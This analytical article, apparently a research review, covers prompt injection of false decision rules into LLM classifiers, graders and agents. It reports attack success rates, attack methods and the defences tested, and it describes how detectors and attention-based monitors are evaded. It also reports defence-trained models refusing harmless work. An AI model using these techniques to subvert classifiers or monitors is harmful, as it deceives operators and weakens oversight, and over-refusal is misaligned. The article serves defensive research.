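Some models followed a rule much less often when it was closer to the text, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues expected. When they moved the word rule for product reviews from before the worked examples to after them, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.5% to 59.5% on GPT-4 and from 91.6% to 51.6% on Mistral-7B. It fell by only three points on Claude and rose slightly on LLaMA2-7B. Some models also followed the rule less often when the instructions were long. When the instruction for film sentences grew from 61 to 1,084 words, the ASR dropped from 89.5% to 39.0% on Mistral-7B but stayed at 100% on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues always put their rule after the text, so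 its effect at the beginning or in the middle of an email is unknown.

The label's ordinary meaning may matter most to whether a model follows a rule, but the evidence seems to conflict. Small models resisted reversed labels, and Laya mostly ignored swapped definitions. Yet GPT-4 followed an equally absurd rule and called a glowing review negative because it contained a meaningless word. This may be because the word rule doesn't change the meaning of "negative". It adds an exception and specifies the answer, so the model only has to detect the word. To follow a swapped definition, the model has to keep answering "no" when everything it has learned about the label points to "yes". Size could also explain part of the difference, since Laya has only about 400 million parameters.

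The rules that Liu and colleagues injected conflict very little with the ordinary meanings of the labels. Links are common in spam, so a rule that requires one only narrows the definition, and a model that follows it can label a lottery email without a link as legitimate. If this is why such rules work, a rule that lottery emails are legitimate should change fewer labels than the rule about links, even though it is simpler and fits the email exactly. Testing each rule separately on the same emails and the same model, without fake reasoning, would check this.

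## Does the effect appear in other models and other decisions?

Liu and colleagues tested five small and mid-sized models on three tasks with two labels each. In two later studies of other models and other kinds of decisions, text from people with no authority over a decision still changed some outcomes, although usually much less often than the false rules changed labels. A study of code review found no clear effect.

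### False rules given to agents

The Amazon benchmark of Zhang and colleagues tests agents that assist a company's staff, maintain an open-source software project or settle disputes in an online marketplace. Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection by the source's authority instead of the text's wording, so planted text is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. In the refund dispute, the user tells the agent to take the amount from the platform's order record, which authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains false text supporting $1,074.99. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a lie about the damage would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer. By the same test, the sender of an email has no right to decide what counts as spam.

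Each of the 90 cases has up to three planted texts of each kind, such as a plain request or a false rule, all written to cause the same harmful outcome. The researchers ran each of the 1,343 texts once on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows the mean success rate without a defence, with intervals from resampling the cases.

| Planted text | Success rate (%) | Difference from a plain request, in points (95% interval) |
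| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request for the harmful outcome | 15.0 | – |
| False decision rule | 21.2 | +6.2 (2.0 to 10.4) |
| False claim about which actions are possible | 19.0 | +4.0 (−2.7 to 10.6) |
| False claim about the current facts | 18.6 | +3.6 (−3.4 to 10.9) |
| False claim about what an action will cause | 13.7 | −1.4 (−6.1 to 3.5) |
| False reading of a recorded value | 12.4 | −2.7 (−8.6 to 2.9) |

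Only the false rule differs from the plain request by more than chance would easily explain. According to the paper's abstract, false claims about possible actions and current facts are also more successful than requests, but the intervals for those two differences include zero.

False rules succeeded more often than plain requests on all five models, by between 2 percentage points on GLM-5 and 11 on Claude Sonnet 4. They also did better in the software project (31.5% against 18.3%) and the marketplace (15.4% against 8.0%), but requests did slightly better for the company assistant (19.2% against 15.7%).

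Some cases lacked usable text of at least one of the six kinds, so the rates in the table come from somewhat different sets of cases. In the 37 cases that had all six, false rules still had a higher rate than requests (15.0% versus 9.4%), but false claims about the facts had the highest, at 21.8%. An attacker who can lie about either the rule or the facts may therefore do better to lie about the facts.

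Across all attacks, including one text per case that combined several kinds of claim, the success rate ranged from 11.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% on DeepSeek V3.1. It was 20.6% on the older Claude Sonnet 4.

### Why are these rates so much lower?

In the main results of the classification experiment, the full text changed 78% to 96% of the correct labels, and the bare rule changed 35% to 62%. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their rates with these, so any explanation of the gap is an inference.

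The most likely reason is that the user, unlike the classifiers' operator, named the source that settles each decision. The agents' responses provide some evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, label what GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the planted text. When these agents openly rejected it, they relied on the source named by the user in about 99% of cases. But GLM-5 openly rejected the text in only 25% of its runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 44%. In most of the other runs the agent never mentioned the text, and we can't tell what protected it. Rerunning the same cases without the sentence that names the source would test this explanation directly.

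A specific harmful result is also harder to cause than a switch between two labels. False rules succeeded 29.9% of the time when the harm was in something the agent wrote, such as an email, but 14.7% when it was in a discrete choice, such as an amount or a recipient. A label is also a discrete choice, so 14.7% is the fairer figure to compare with the success rate for switching labels, and it makes the gap even wider.

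The lack of fake reasoning probably explains less. Most of the Amazon texts made only one kind of claim, so they didn't pair a false rule with a made-up check of the case. But texts that combined several kinds of claim succeeded only 21.8% of the time, hardly more often than texts with only a false rule.

The two experiments also have no models in common. The Amazon study used larger ones, some of them commercial. Running the Singapore emails on the Amazon models would show how much of the gap is due to the models.

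An attacker who can try many versions of a message has a much higher chance of success than the average of 17.0%. For the average model, at least one of the single-claim texts worked in 51 of the 90 cases.

### What defences did for the agents

Zhang and colleagues also ran the attacks against existing defences, which they adapted to their agents. The table gives, in per cent, the mean success rates for three kinds of attack and the share of tasks the agents completed when not attacked.

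| Defence | False rule | Plain request | False claim about the facts | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.2 | 15.0 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Marking retrieved text as data (Spotlighting) | 19.0 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 98.7 |
| Repeating the user's request (Sandwich) | 10.9 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 98.5 |
| Telling the agent which sources to trust | 10.9 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 99.3 |
| Removing suspected injections (DRIFT's isolator) | 5.4 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
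| Restricting the agent's actions (Progent) | 18.6 | 12.4 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
| Requiring evidence for each action (ARGUS) | 11.1 | 8.1 | 12.3 | 78.9 |
| Tracking where each value came from (CaMeL) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of their tasks, which is too few to be useful. Among the defences that left agents usable, removing suspected injections worked best. It reduced the success of false rules by about three quarters, but reduced the success of false claims about the facts by only a third.

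In the Amazon tests, a detector that saw only the item with the planted text flagged 99.3% of the false rules, 98.9% of the plain requests and 66.3% of the false claims about the facts. The rate for false rules is surprisingly high. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) argues that current defences mostly miss false claims because they contain no instruction to detect, but in these tests that was truer of facts than of rules. The detector looked for any passage that seemed meant to influence a decision, and a rule about refunds in a buyer's evidence plainly fits that description. After the researchers rewrote the texts to avoid detection, it still flagged 71.5% of the rules and 31.9% of the factual claims.

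Progent failed for a different reason. It checks which tools an agent uses and with what kinds of values, but these attacks make the agent use the right tool with a wrong value. On the two models the researchers examined closely, it blocked fewer than 8% of the harmful actions. The wrong labels that Gemma gave in the correct format would also pass this kind of check.

Telling the agent which sources to trust halved the rate at which false rules succeeded, which again suggests that naming the right source matters. The instructions in the table were specific to each setting. A general ranking, with the system's settings above the user and the user above retrieved text, reduced the rate only to 15.3%. Zhang and colleagues warn that both versions state the principles they used to build the cases, so they may help less elsewhere.

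These results all come from simulated businesses. The researchers drafted the cases with a language model and designed each task so that the agent would have to make the decision the attack targeted, which a real attacker can't count on.

### Comments that add no facts

The Jev study by Wang and colleagues concerns decisions closer to classification. *Typed decision models* such as Jev return only a probability, an option or a score, so software can act on their answers directly. The case descriptions they read often include text from outsiders, such as customers' replies to a support ticket.

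Wang and colleagues wanted to know when a changed decision is actually wrong. They treat the correct decision *D*\* as the result of applying a rule *R* to the facts *F*:

*D*\* = *R*(*F*)

The question sets the rule, *R*, and the original record and updates from authorised sources supply the facts, *F*. A change of decision is *legitimate* if an authorised update to the facts caused it, and any other change is *manipulation*. If outsiders add comments that contain no new facts, *R* and *F* stay the same, and so does the correct decision, *D*\*. A model that was right before the comments and then changes its answer must therefore be wrong, and we know this without judging the new answer on its merits. The proposed defence, the Provenance Gate, uses the same distinction and lets only authorised sources change a decision.

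This avoids the problem with filler in spam, because the comments are separate from the record and labeled as external.

The researchers took 100 questions from each of three datasets and attacked those that Jev answered correctly. One language model wrote the comments, and a second check, done without the correct answer, discarded any that added a fact, gave an order or claimed authority. The researchers used Jev's probabilities to search for comments that worked. A newer model that had taken no part in the search then rechecked the successes. The table includes only changes that went clearly past the boundary between two answers.

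| Task | Correct decisions attacked | Changed | Changed and passed the later check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 91 | 20 (22.0%) | 16 (17.6%) |
| Conclusions from a long story (MuSR) | 67 | 44 (65.7%) | 40 (59.7%) |
| Film reviews on a five-level scale (SST-5) | 58 | 11 (19.0%) | 9 (15.5%) |
| All | 216 | 75 (34.7%) | 65 (30.1%) |

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since the stories account for more than half of the changes. Judging a story means assessing a long text as a whole, which leaves more room for argument than a question about one passage.

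In a smaller test with 18 records, an explicit rule that a program could apply determined every correct answer. Jev followed only 5 of 42 misleading additions. kev-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, followed none, although the comments in the main experiment changed 47% of its correct decisions. But nobody had searched for effective additions for the smaller test, so the explicit rule may not be the only reason the models followed so few.

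On film reviews, Jev had to rate the original review and not the comments. The five rating levels are so fine that Jev's rating matched the dataset's label for only 58 of the 100 reviews. In one successful attack, two comments presented a sarcastic remark in the review as praise, and Jev's score on the scale from 0 to 4 rose from 0.50 (negative) to 2.01 (neutral). That is a smaller change than the switch from negative to positive in the IMDb tests. The share of attacks counted as successful rises from 19.0% to 43.1% if we include every rating that left the correct level, however narrowly.

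These rates are for a persistent attacker, who needed an average of 14.3 queries to Jev for each success and could see its probabilities each time. A spammer usually can't see a mail filter's probabilities. A single fixed comment that named a wrong answer changed only 5.3% of the film ratings, or about three reviews, while a neutral note changed one. When a stronger model wrote the comments, though, the share of changes that passed the later check rose from 34% to 58% on a subset of 59 items.

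The attack changed 47% to 67% of the correct decisions made by the five other typed models, compared with 15% to 31% of Jev's on the same items. None of these models has more than 9 billion parameters. On film reviews alone, the comments changed 55 of their 131 correct ratings (42%) before the later check.

### Arguing about the criterion

The most effective comments reinterpreted the criterion in the question, for example by proposing a looser, everyday reading of it. They moved Jev's answers two to four times as far on average as any other kind, and made up 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. Such a comment resembles a mild injected rule, because it is meant to change how the model applies the operator's policy, though it doesn't add a new one. The attack also worked without these comments, changing 15 decisions compared with 20 when they were included, a difference that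 could easily be chance.

The definition of manipulation also has a weakness when a comment argues about the criterion. If a question leaves its criterion open, *R* may have more than one reasonable reading, and the comment may merely favour a different reading from the dataset's. The changed answer then disagrees with the dataset's label but isn't obviously wrong. This matters most for film ratings, where two careful readers could differ by a level, and least for yes/no questions that the passage clearly answers.

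The definition is also hard to reconcile with how Wang and colleagues treat JevOut, an earlier attack that adds sentences to the record itself. JevOut changed 56.6% of Jev's correct decisions, but only 10.9% after the same check, because most of its successes relied on new facts. They discount those successes because a decision that changes with the facts may be correct. But under their own definition, a fact invented by an attacker is not an authorised update, so these changes are also manipulation. A better reason to discount them is that Jev could not know that the facts in its record were false.

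The study helps narrow down why models accept criteria from outsiders. Typed models write no reasoning, so they can't be quoting a criterion and then adopting it. The comments were also labeled and included no claim of authority, so the models were less likely to be mistaken about who was speaking, though Ye and colleagues' work suggests that models don't rely much on labels. The simplest explanation is that the models gave weight to a criterion because it was in their input.

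As with Qwen3-4B, Jev's resistance to commands gave it little protection. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wang and colleagues report that injected commands steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target. This rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for comments, where any wrong answer counted as a success. They also cite a Datadog Security Labs report on a fake classification policy placed in Jev's input, the closest match to an injected rule among the attacks on this model.

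### Models that grade other text

Developers also use language models to grade essays, code and other models' answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes such a grader as a function of the samples it evaluates and a context that includes the grading criteria. Like the classifier, the grader receives criteria in one part of its input and text from someone with a stake in the result in the other.

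Graders can be influenced, as Maloyan and colleagues showed with two small models. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that superficial formatting alone could make a model judge allow content it had blocked. Neither result isolates the effect of a false grading criterion. The attacks in *The Ranking Blind Spot* that changed the standard of relevance come closer, but they targeted rankings. A fair test would add a false criterion to one copy of an essay and an irrelevant criterion of equal length to another, then compare their scores.

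### Code review and the null result

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general weakness. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one known security flaw, and asked eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to find the flaws. He used code comments, which have no effect on how a program runs, to claim falsely that someone had already audited the code or that other safeguards made it secure. Compared with the same code without comments, the detection rate changed by between −5% and +4%, depending on the model, and none of these changes was statistically significant. More elaborate claims, with named reviewers or references to real standards, were no better at fooling the models on the 30 programs where he tried them.

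A test on 100 programs could miss a loss of a few points, but not an effect as large as the one on toxic comments. Keyword scoring might also hide some of the effect, because it could count an answer as a detection even if the answer names a flaw only to dismiss it.

Thornton's explanation is that a reviewer can verify a flaw in the code, whereas other judgements are more subjective. He contrasts this with Keuper's experiment on model-written peer reviews of scientific papers, in which simple embedded instructions produced scores of up to 100% on a measure of bias. The explanation fits the Jev results, where long stories left more room for persuasion than explicit rules. It fits the classification experiment less well, because it is just as easy to verify whether a lottery email asks for bank details. A false rule makes that fact irrelevant instead of denying it. A false audit claim doesn't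 change the definition of a flaw, so Thornton's result is little evidence about the effect of false criteria.

His comments were also fixed in advance, and studies with more persistent attackers reached the opposite conclusion. In *ALIBI* (2026), comments tailored to the code and adapted to the detector consistently suppressed correct reports of flaws. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real flaws from review systems in production. Cruder texts could backfire by arousing suspicion. *Adversarial deception*, Cloudflare's report on its own tests, gives a 53% detection rate for malicious code when the planted comments were most effective.

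*Trusting the Tool* also cites a study by Shahriar and colleagues, who added cues to the code, such as the result of an earlier analysis, and found that all eight models they tested were susceptible. The cues mainly changed how readily a model reported a flaw, and had less effect on how well it distinguished flawed code from sound code. A false rule that only changed how readily a model gave a particular label would push every answer towards one label. Such a shift can't explain the highest rates in the classification experiment, where labels must have changed in both directions, but it could explain some of the lower ones.

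### Newer models and systems in use

Zhang et al. and Thornton tested models released between 2024 and early 2026. Jev is newer but specialised. None of the three studies included attacks on the leading general-purpose models released since mid-2026, so we can't infer from them how often those models would accept a false rule. The drop from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Amazon study suggests that newer models may resist better, but it is only one comparison.

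There is even less evidence from systems in use. The closest is the code-review result of Alexopoulos and colleagues, although it came from an experiment, not a real attack. Check Point's *AI Evasion* documents a real but failed attempt, in which malware contained text meant to make AI tools classify it as harmless. The security company calls it the first known case of its kind.

None of these studies measured the effect of false rules on a working comment-moderation service, advertising-review system or email filter, so the laboratory rates may not apply to them. A mail provider may also consider the sender's history and the number of user complaints, so a wrong label from the language model might not decide what happens to the email. A forum that removes comments based only on the model's label would be more vulnerable to false rules.

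## What makes a classifier less likely to adopt an injected rule?

The easiest remedy is to change the operator's prompt. Liu and colleagues tried three changes on Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. The first is a warning that the data may contain malicious additions and that the model should stick to its task. The second is a reminder not to follow any instructions or commands in the data. The third repeats the task after the data, so that the sender's text doesn't come last. All three assume an attacker who gives orders, and none mentions false criteria.

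The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on emails, in per cent. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Added text | Qwen3-4B: no defence | Warning | Reminder | Task repeated | Gemma-3-27B: no defence | Warning | Reminder | Task repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False rule with fake reasoning | 92.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
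| Bare rule | 59.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 67.2 | 45.5 | 33.7 | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Filler | – | – | – | – | 30.7 | 26.0 | 24.2 | 29.6 |
| Plain command | 41.7 | 5.0 | 25.8 | 34.0 | 100.0 | 21.8 | 80.0 | 90.4 |
| Command combined with other tricks | 100.0 | 64.2 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 100.0 | 67.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Made-up conversation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 94.3 |

The warning greatly weakened direct commands but only slightly weakened the full false rule. On Qwen3-4B, the combined command fell from 100% to 64.2%, while the rule fell only from 92.7% to 86.9%. The rule's largest drop on any task was 8.5 points, on comments with the reminder, and on Gemma it never dropped. The difference was even larger on reviews, where the warning cut the combined command on Gemma from 100% to 1.6% while the rule stayed at 94%.

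These defences don't stop every command either. The made-up conversation's success rate on Qwen3-4B stayed at 100% on all three tasks, whatever the operator added. Repeating the task even raised the success rate of one attack, a fake answer followed by a new command, from 38.8% to 66.1% when Gemma judged comments.

Part of the bare rule's drop on Gemma comes from the filler's drop, so the rule may be less sensitive to the warning than it looks. The rule's margin over filler fell from 14.8 points to 7.7 with the warning but rose to 24.8 with the reminder. If the operator's wording protected Gemma from the rule itself, both the warning and the reminder should have lowered the margin.

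A warning about opinions fits a false rule better than a warning about orders. Wang and colleagues told Jev that the appended comments were unverified opinions that must not change its answer. This warning stopped 41 of their 75 successful attacks and barely affected accuracy without an attack (220 correct answers out of 300, against 219). But when the researchers searched for new comments with the warning in place, successes fell only from 20 to 14 on 59 items. On the five other typed models, the same warning stopped only 40 of 225 attacks. Marking every gap between words in the comments worked better on three of those models and worse on the other two, so an operator would have to test such defences on the model in use.

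### Training a model to separate instructions from data

StruQ and SecAlign are training methods meant to change how a model treats text from outsiders. In StruQ, the operator's software puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of a fixed format. Developers train the model on examples with commands in the data so that it learns to follow only the instruction part.

SecAlign uses pairs of answers to the same input, which contains an injected command. One answer, *y*⁺, does what the operator asked, and the other, *y*⁻, obeys the command. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, describe the training as direct preference optimisation, a standard method that minimises, for each pair,

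−log σ(β × [log(π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻))])

Here π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability before training, β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours *y*⁺ over *y*⁻ more than it did before training.

If an email orders the model to write a poem, the preferred response *y*⁺ is a label and the rejected response *y*⁻ is a poem. A false rule offers no such contrast, since the right and wrong answers are both labels that answer the operator's question. The training could still help if the model has learned not to let the data determine how it does the task. If it has only learned to ignore orders, it may follow an injected rule.

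Liu and colleagues tested models trained with each method. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Added text | StruQ: comments | StruQ: reviews | StruQ: emails | SecAlign: comments | SecAlign: reviews | SecAlign: emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False rule with fake reasoning | 47.3 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 15.2 | 22.8 | 55.3 |
| Plain command | 14.2 | 9.5 | 37.9 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
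| Command combined with other tricks | 18.1 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 12.2 |
| Made-up conversation | 12.3 | 7.2 | 39.6 | 15.4 | 3.4 | 84.8 |

The paper concludes that false rules can bypass both StruQ and SecAlign. This is reasonable for StruQ, where the rule beat all six hijacking attacks on every task. SecAlign did much better on comments, where it held the rule to a 15.2% success rate, about the same as the made-up conversation. On emails the rule reached 55.3%, but the made-up conversation reached 84.8%, so the weakness on that task isn't specific to rules. Under SecAlign, the rule had a clear lead only on reviews.

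It is hard to tell how much either method helped, because Liu and colleagues don't name the base models behind these figures or report how often the rule worked on them before training. StruQ would have halved the rule's effect on comments if the rule had changed 95% of the correct labels before training, but would have done almost nothing if it had changed 50%. There is also no filler control for these models. All seven attacks had their highest SecAlign rate on emails, perhaps because almost any odd addition makes an email look like spam.

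A natural next step, which Liu and colleagues didn't try, would be to train on false rules directly. In each pair, *y*⁺ would be the correct label and *y*⁻ the label the rule implies. The training set would also need pairs with the same rules in the operator's instruction and the preference reversed, or the model might learn to ignore rules altogether.

### What defence training can cost

The ASR counts only items that a model labels correctly without an attack, so it would not show whether a defence made the classifier worse in general. Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the StruQ and SecAlign models on unaltered text. Li and Zhao tested for this kind of decline in agents. They gave 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks to models with and without defence training, and mixed attack-like phrases into about 30% of the tools' results. They also counted how often the agent's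 first step, taken before it had seen any outside text, was a valid action.

| Model | Training | Valid first step (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta's version of SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
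| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

The StruQ models mostly failed by producing malformed actions, and the SecAlign models by refusing to use their tools. One SecAlign model, asked to find a report in a folder, answered that it couldn't access files. Li and Zhao say that defence training "systematically destroys agent competence", which overstates their results. Llama-3-8B with StruQ recovered from most of its bad first steps and completed 80.4% of the tasks. Meta's version of SecAlign completed almost as many as Llama-3-8B without defence training, though the comparison is imperfect because Meta's model builds on Llama-3.1.

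Defensive training can do less harm to a classifier than to an agent, because a classifier only has to produce a label. False alarms are the more relevant problem. Li and Zhao tested 61 harmless technical passages containing words such as "bypass" and "override". Llama-3-8B refused none of them before defensive training, 70.5% after StruQ and 24.6% after SecAlign. The refusal rates would probably be much lower on ordinary text, because the researchers built this test to expose particular failures and included harmless items that the untrained model accepts and a trained one refuses.

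Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the 289 attacks in the same test before SecAlign training, but only 26.7% afterwards. Li and Zhao count this as a loss of security. However, SecAlign trains a model to continue the operator's task rather than refuse, and some of the attacks were harmful requests disguised as something else, such as research for a novel. A defence against injected commands would not obviously help against those requests.

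A likely cause of the false refusals is shortcut learning in the defence. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) explains that the attacks in many training sets come late in the prompt, contain particular strings or belong to a few topics. A model can reduce its training errors by rejecting any text with one of these features, whether or not it is an attack. An email classifier might then treat an IT department's honest message about overriding a setting as an attack, but accept a false rule in unfamiliar words. Training on false rules would carry the same risk if the rules always came at the end of the email, where Liu and colleagues put theirs.

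### Watching where the model attends

Detection leaves the model unchanged and looks for signs that an input contains an attack. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) looks for these signs in the model's attention heads, each of which computes how much weight to give to every earlier token. Hung and colleagues found that, in some heads, the last token of the prompt gives less weight to the operator's instruction when the data contains a competing command.

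To find these heads, they took 30 random sentences, with and without a simple injected command. They kept a head only if its average weight on the instruction was clearly higher without the command, by more than four standard deviations of the clean scores plus four of the attacked ones. In Llama-3-8B, about 0.3% of the heads passed. If *H* is the set of these heads and *A*ₕ(*I*) is the total weight that head *h* gives to the instruction, then

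Focus Score = (1/|*H*|) × Σ *A*ₕ(*I*)

where the sum runs over the heads in *H*. An input whose score falls below a chosen threshold counts as an attack. The published code actually uses *A*ₕ(*I*) / (*A*ₕ(*I*) + *A*ₕ(*D*)), the instruction's share of the weight on the instruction and the data *D* together, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*.

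On two collections of injected commands and five models, the score's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00, so an attack nearly always had a lower score than a clean input. The method relies on attacks drawing attention away from the instruction, which a false rule need not do, because the model still has to follow the instruction to apply the rule. The score still fell on all three tasks when Liu and colleagues added the rule, though less than it did with commands, and they write that the clean and altered inputs "remain separable".

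This is encouraging, but they show only a plot of the score's distribution, without an AUROC, a threshold or a false-alarm rate. An operator needs the false-alarm rate above all, because injected rules are presumably rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 emails contain one, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 95 altered emails and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Liu and colleagues also give no scores for filler, so we can't tell whether the score responds to the rule or to any 200 extra tokens, although Hung and colleagues found that length alone had little effect.

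Kawasaki and Lee retested the method on the same five models. The average AUROC was 0.97 on short inputs, 0.89 on emails and only 0.57, little better than chance, on long tool results in simulated banking and messaging tasks. The email result, the most relevant here, comes from 272 attacks on an email assistant. Each was paired with a version of the same email from which a language model had removed the injection, so the topic couldn't give the attack away. Using similar emails to choose the attention heads raised the AUROC to 0.93. The method failed on long inputs partly because many heads in the one model examined gave the original instruction more weight during an attack, whereas the Focus Score assumes they give it less. That test had only 51 samples.

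Results on newer models are more mixed. Gupta and Tembey applied the method to Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. It distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.887, respectively, but the AUROCs for failed attacks were 0.691 and 0.636. Missing a failed attack matters less for a classifier, because the label is still correct. However, all these attacks tried to make the model do something the user hadn't asked for, and none was a false classification rule. The researchers set no detection threshold, and their attackers never saw the detector's scores.

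An attacker who did see them could search for a wording that changes the label while keeping the score high. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but false rules already score closer to clean inputs than commands do. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it. Hung and colleagues describe its overhead as negligible, but in Kawasaki and Lee's tests, storing the attention weights for an input of 2,048 tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. They think a better implementation could reduce this.

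### Deciding without the outsiders' text

Wang and colleagues' Provenance Gate avoids the problem of recognising an attack. The operator's software divides the input into the original record *s*₀, additions *A* from authorised sources and additions *U* from everyone else. Whatever the model decides when it sees everything, the software returns the decision that it reaches without *U*:

*D* = *M*(*s*₀ + *A*)

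where *M* is the model's decision on a fixed question. If including *U* changes the decision, the software rejects the change and reports it. With no authorised additions, this costs no extra query, because the application already has the model's decision on the record. Otherwise it costs one.

That query is necessary even when the decision seems unchanged. Suppose a model approves a refund. An authorised update then shows that the customer has already received the money, but the model approves the refund again because of a comment from the customer. The first and last decisions are the same, so software that looked only for changes would miss the attack.

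An addition from an authorised source can also change a decision improperly, by changing how the question is interpreted instead of updating the facts. The same query therefore includes a question about whether any authorised addition changes the decision rule. If the model's probability for "no" is below 50%, a changed decision goes to a human reviewer. A case also goes to a reviewer if the model's answer without *U* lies exactly on the boundary between two decisions.

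No wording of *U* can affect *D*, because *U* isn't part of the input from which the model computes *D*. This holds only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the software labels every source correctly. The gate stopped all 300 successful attacks that the researchers replayed on six models. It doesn't make the model more accurate, though, so it doesn't correct mistakes the model makes on the original record. It also rejects changes when an outsider points out a real error. In a small test on the smallest model, it wrongly held or sent to a reviewer 45.5% of the authorised updates, compared with none on Jev.

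The gate can't protect a spam filter from a rule in the email itself. In the lottery example, the filter should return the label *f*(*I*, *x*), but it receives *x* + *r* as one text by one author. Removing everything the sender wrote would leave nothing to classify, so a person or program would have to read the email and decide which sentences to cut, and the sender can write the rule so that it isn't cut. Wang and colleagues exclude unlabelled text inside the record, such as this rule, from their guarantee.

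The gate could still help when a classifier reads other people's text along with the item it is judging. If a forum's software shows the model a comment and users' reports about it, the gate would neutralise a false rule in a report but not one in the comment. Labelling each paragraph of an email separately would be a rough substitute, since a rule in one paragraph couldn't affect the labels of the others. But the sender could repeat the rule in every paragraph, and the model would lose the context that often makes a paragraph harmless.

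### Looking for rules, stating criteria and asking a person

The tested remedy that comes closest to targeting false rules is a filter adapted from the gate. Wang and colleagues applied the gate's question about changed rules to the outsiders' comments, and discarded the comments when the model flagged them as changing or reinterpreting the rule. The model flagged 46 of the 51 comments that had reinterpreted the criterion. When the researchers searched for new attacks against this filter, they succeeded on 8 of 60 items, down from 21, a larger drop than any of the prompt defences achieved. Six of the eight successful attacks relied on other kinds of argument.

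This fits the Amazon results, in which a detector caught nearly all false rules until the researchers reworded them. An operator can't discard an email the way Wang and colleagues discarded comments, but could send a flagged email to a person or count the flag as evidence of spam. The detector would also flag an email in which two mail administrators discuss their filter. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many helpful comments their detector would discard.

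Operators could also state their own criteria more fully. Wang and colleagues recommend explicit thresholds and definitions, arguing that a vague question leaves more room for an outsider's interpretation. Their small test with explicit rules supports this only for some models. Jev and kev-9B resisted most or all of the misleading additions, but Laya followed 56.2% and the smallest kev model 46.2%. The researchers didn't run the same questions with a vaguer rule, so we can't tell how much the explicit one helped.

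The toxicity prompt in the Singapore experiment is a reason for doubt. Under its definition, rudeness alone is enough to make a comment toxic. This contradicts an injected rule that makes some other feature necessary, yet Gemma usually followed the rule. A stronger version would add that the operator's list is complete and that the model must ignore any criterion in the comment. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a prompt, but it would be easy to test on the same comments, with both the bare rule and the full text.

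Human review has been only partly tested. Wang and colleagues examined a rule that would send Jev's answers to a person whenever the model was unsure, for instance when it gave "yes" a probability between 40% and 60%. Reviewers would have received 48 of the 75 successful attacks, but also 26% of the correct decisions made when there was no attack. After a new search for attacks, successes fell only from 21 to 13 on 60 items, because an attacker who can see the probabilities can keep searching until the model is confidently wrong. Nobody measured how well people would judge the items sent to them.

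Disagreement between two classifiers might be a better trigger than low confidence. The word-counting spam filter of Androutsopoulos and colleagues can't apply a rule about links, because it doesn't interpret sentences at all. If a language model is right on 95% of emails and such a filter on 90%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14

or 14% of ordinary mail, which is a lot of reading for the reviewers. In return, a false rule that fools the language model would usually produce a disagreement and so reach a person, who would see a spam policy in the middle of a lottery email. To get through, the sender would have to fool the word filter as well, perhaps by padding the email with the vocabulary of ordinary office mail. None of these studies tried this arrangement on comments, reviews or emails.

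## Does following a false rule show that the model did not understand the text?

Following a false rule does not by itself show that the model misunderstood the text. A classifier that labels a scathing film review positive may have missed that the review is scathing, or it may have recognized this and still applied an injected rule that it should have rejected. The wrong label is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. The model needs to get better at reading reviews in the first case and at distinguishing whose criteria to apply in the second.

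### One shortcut for another

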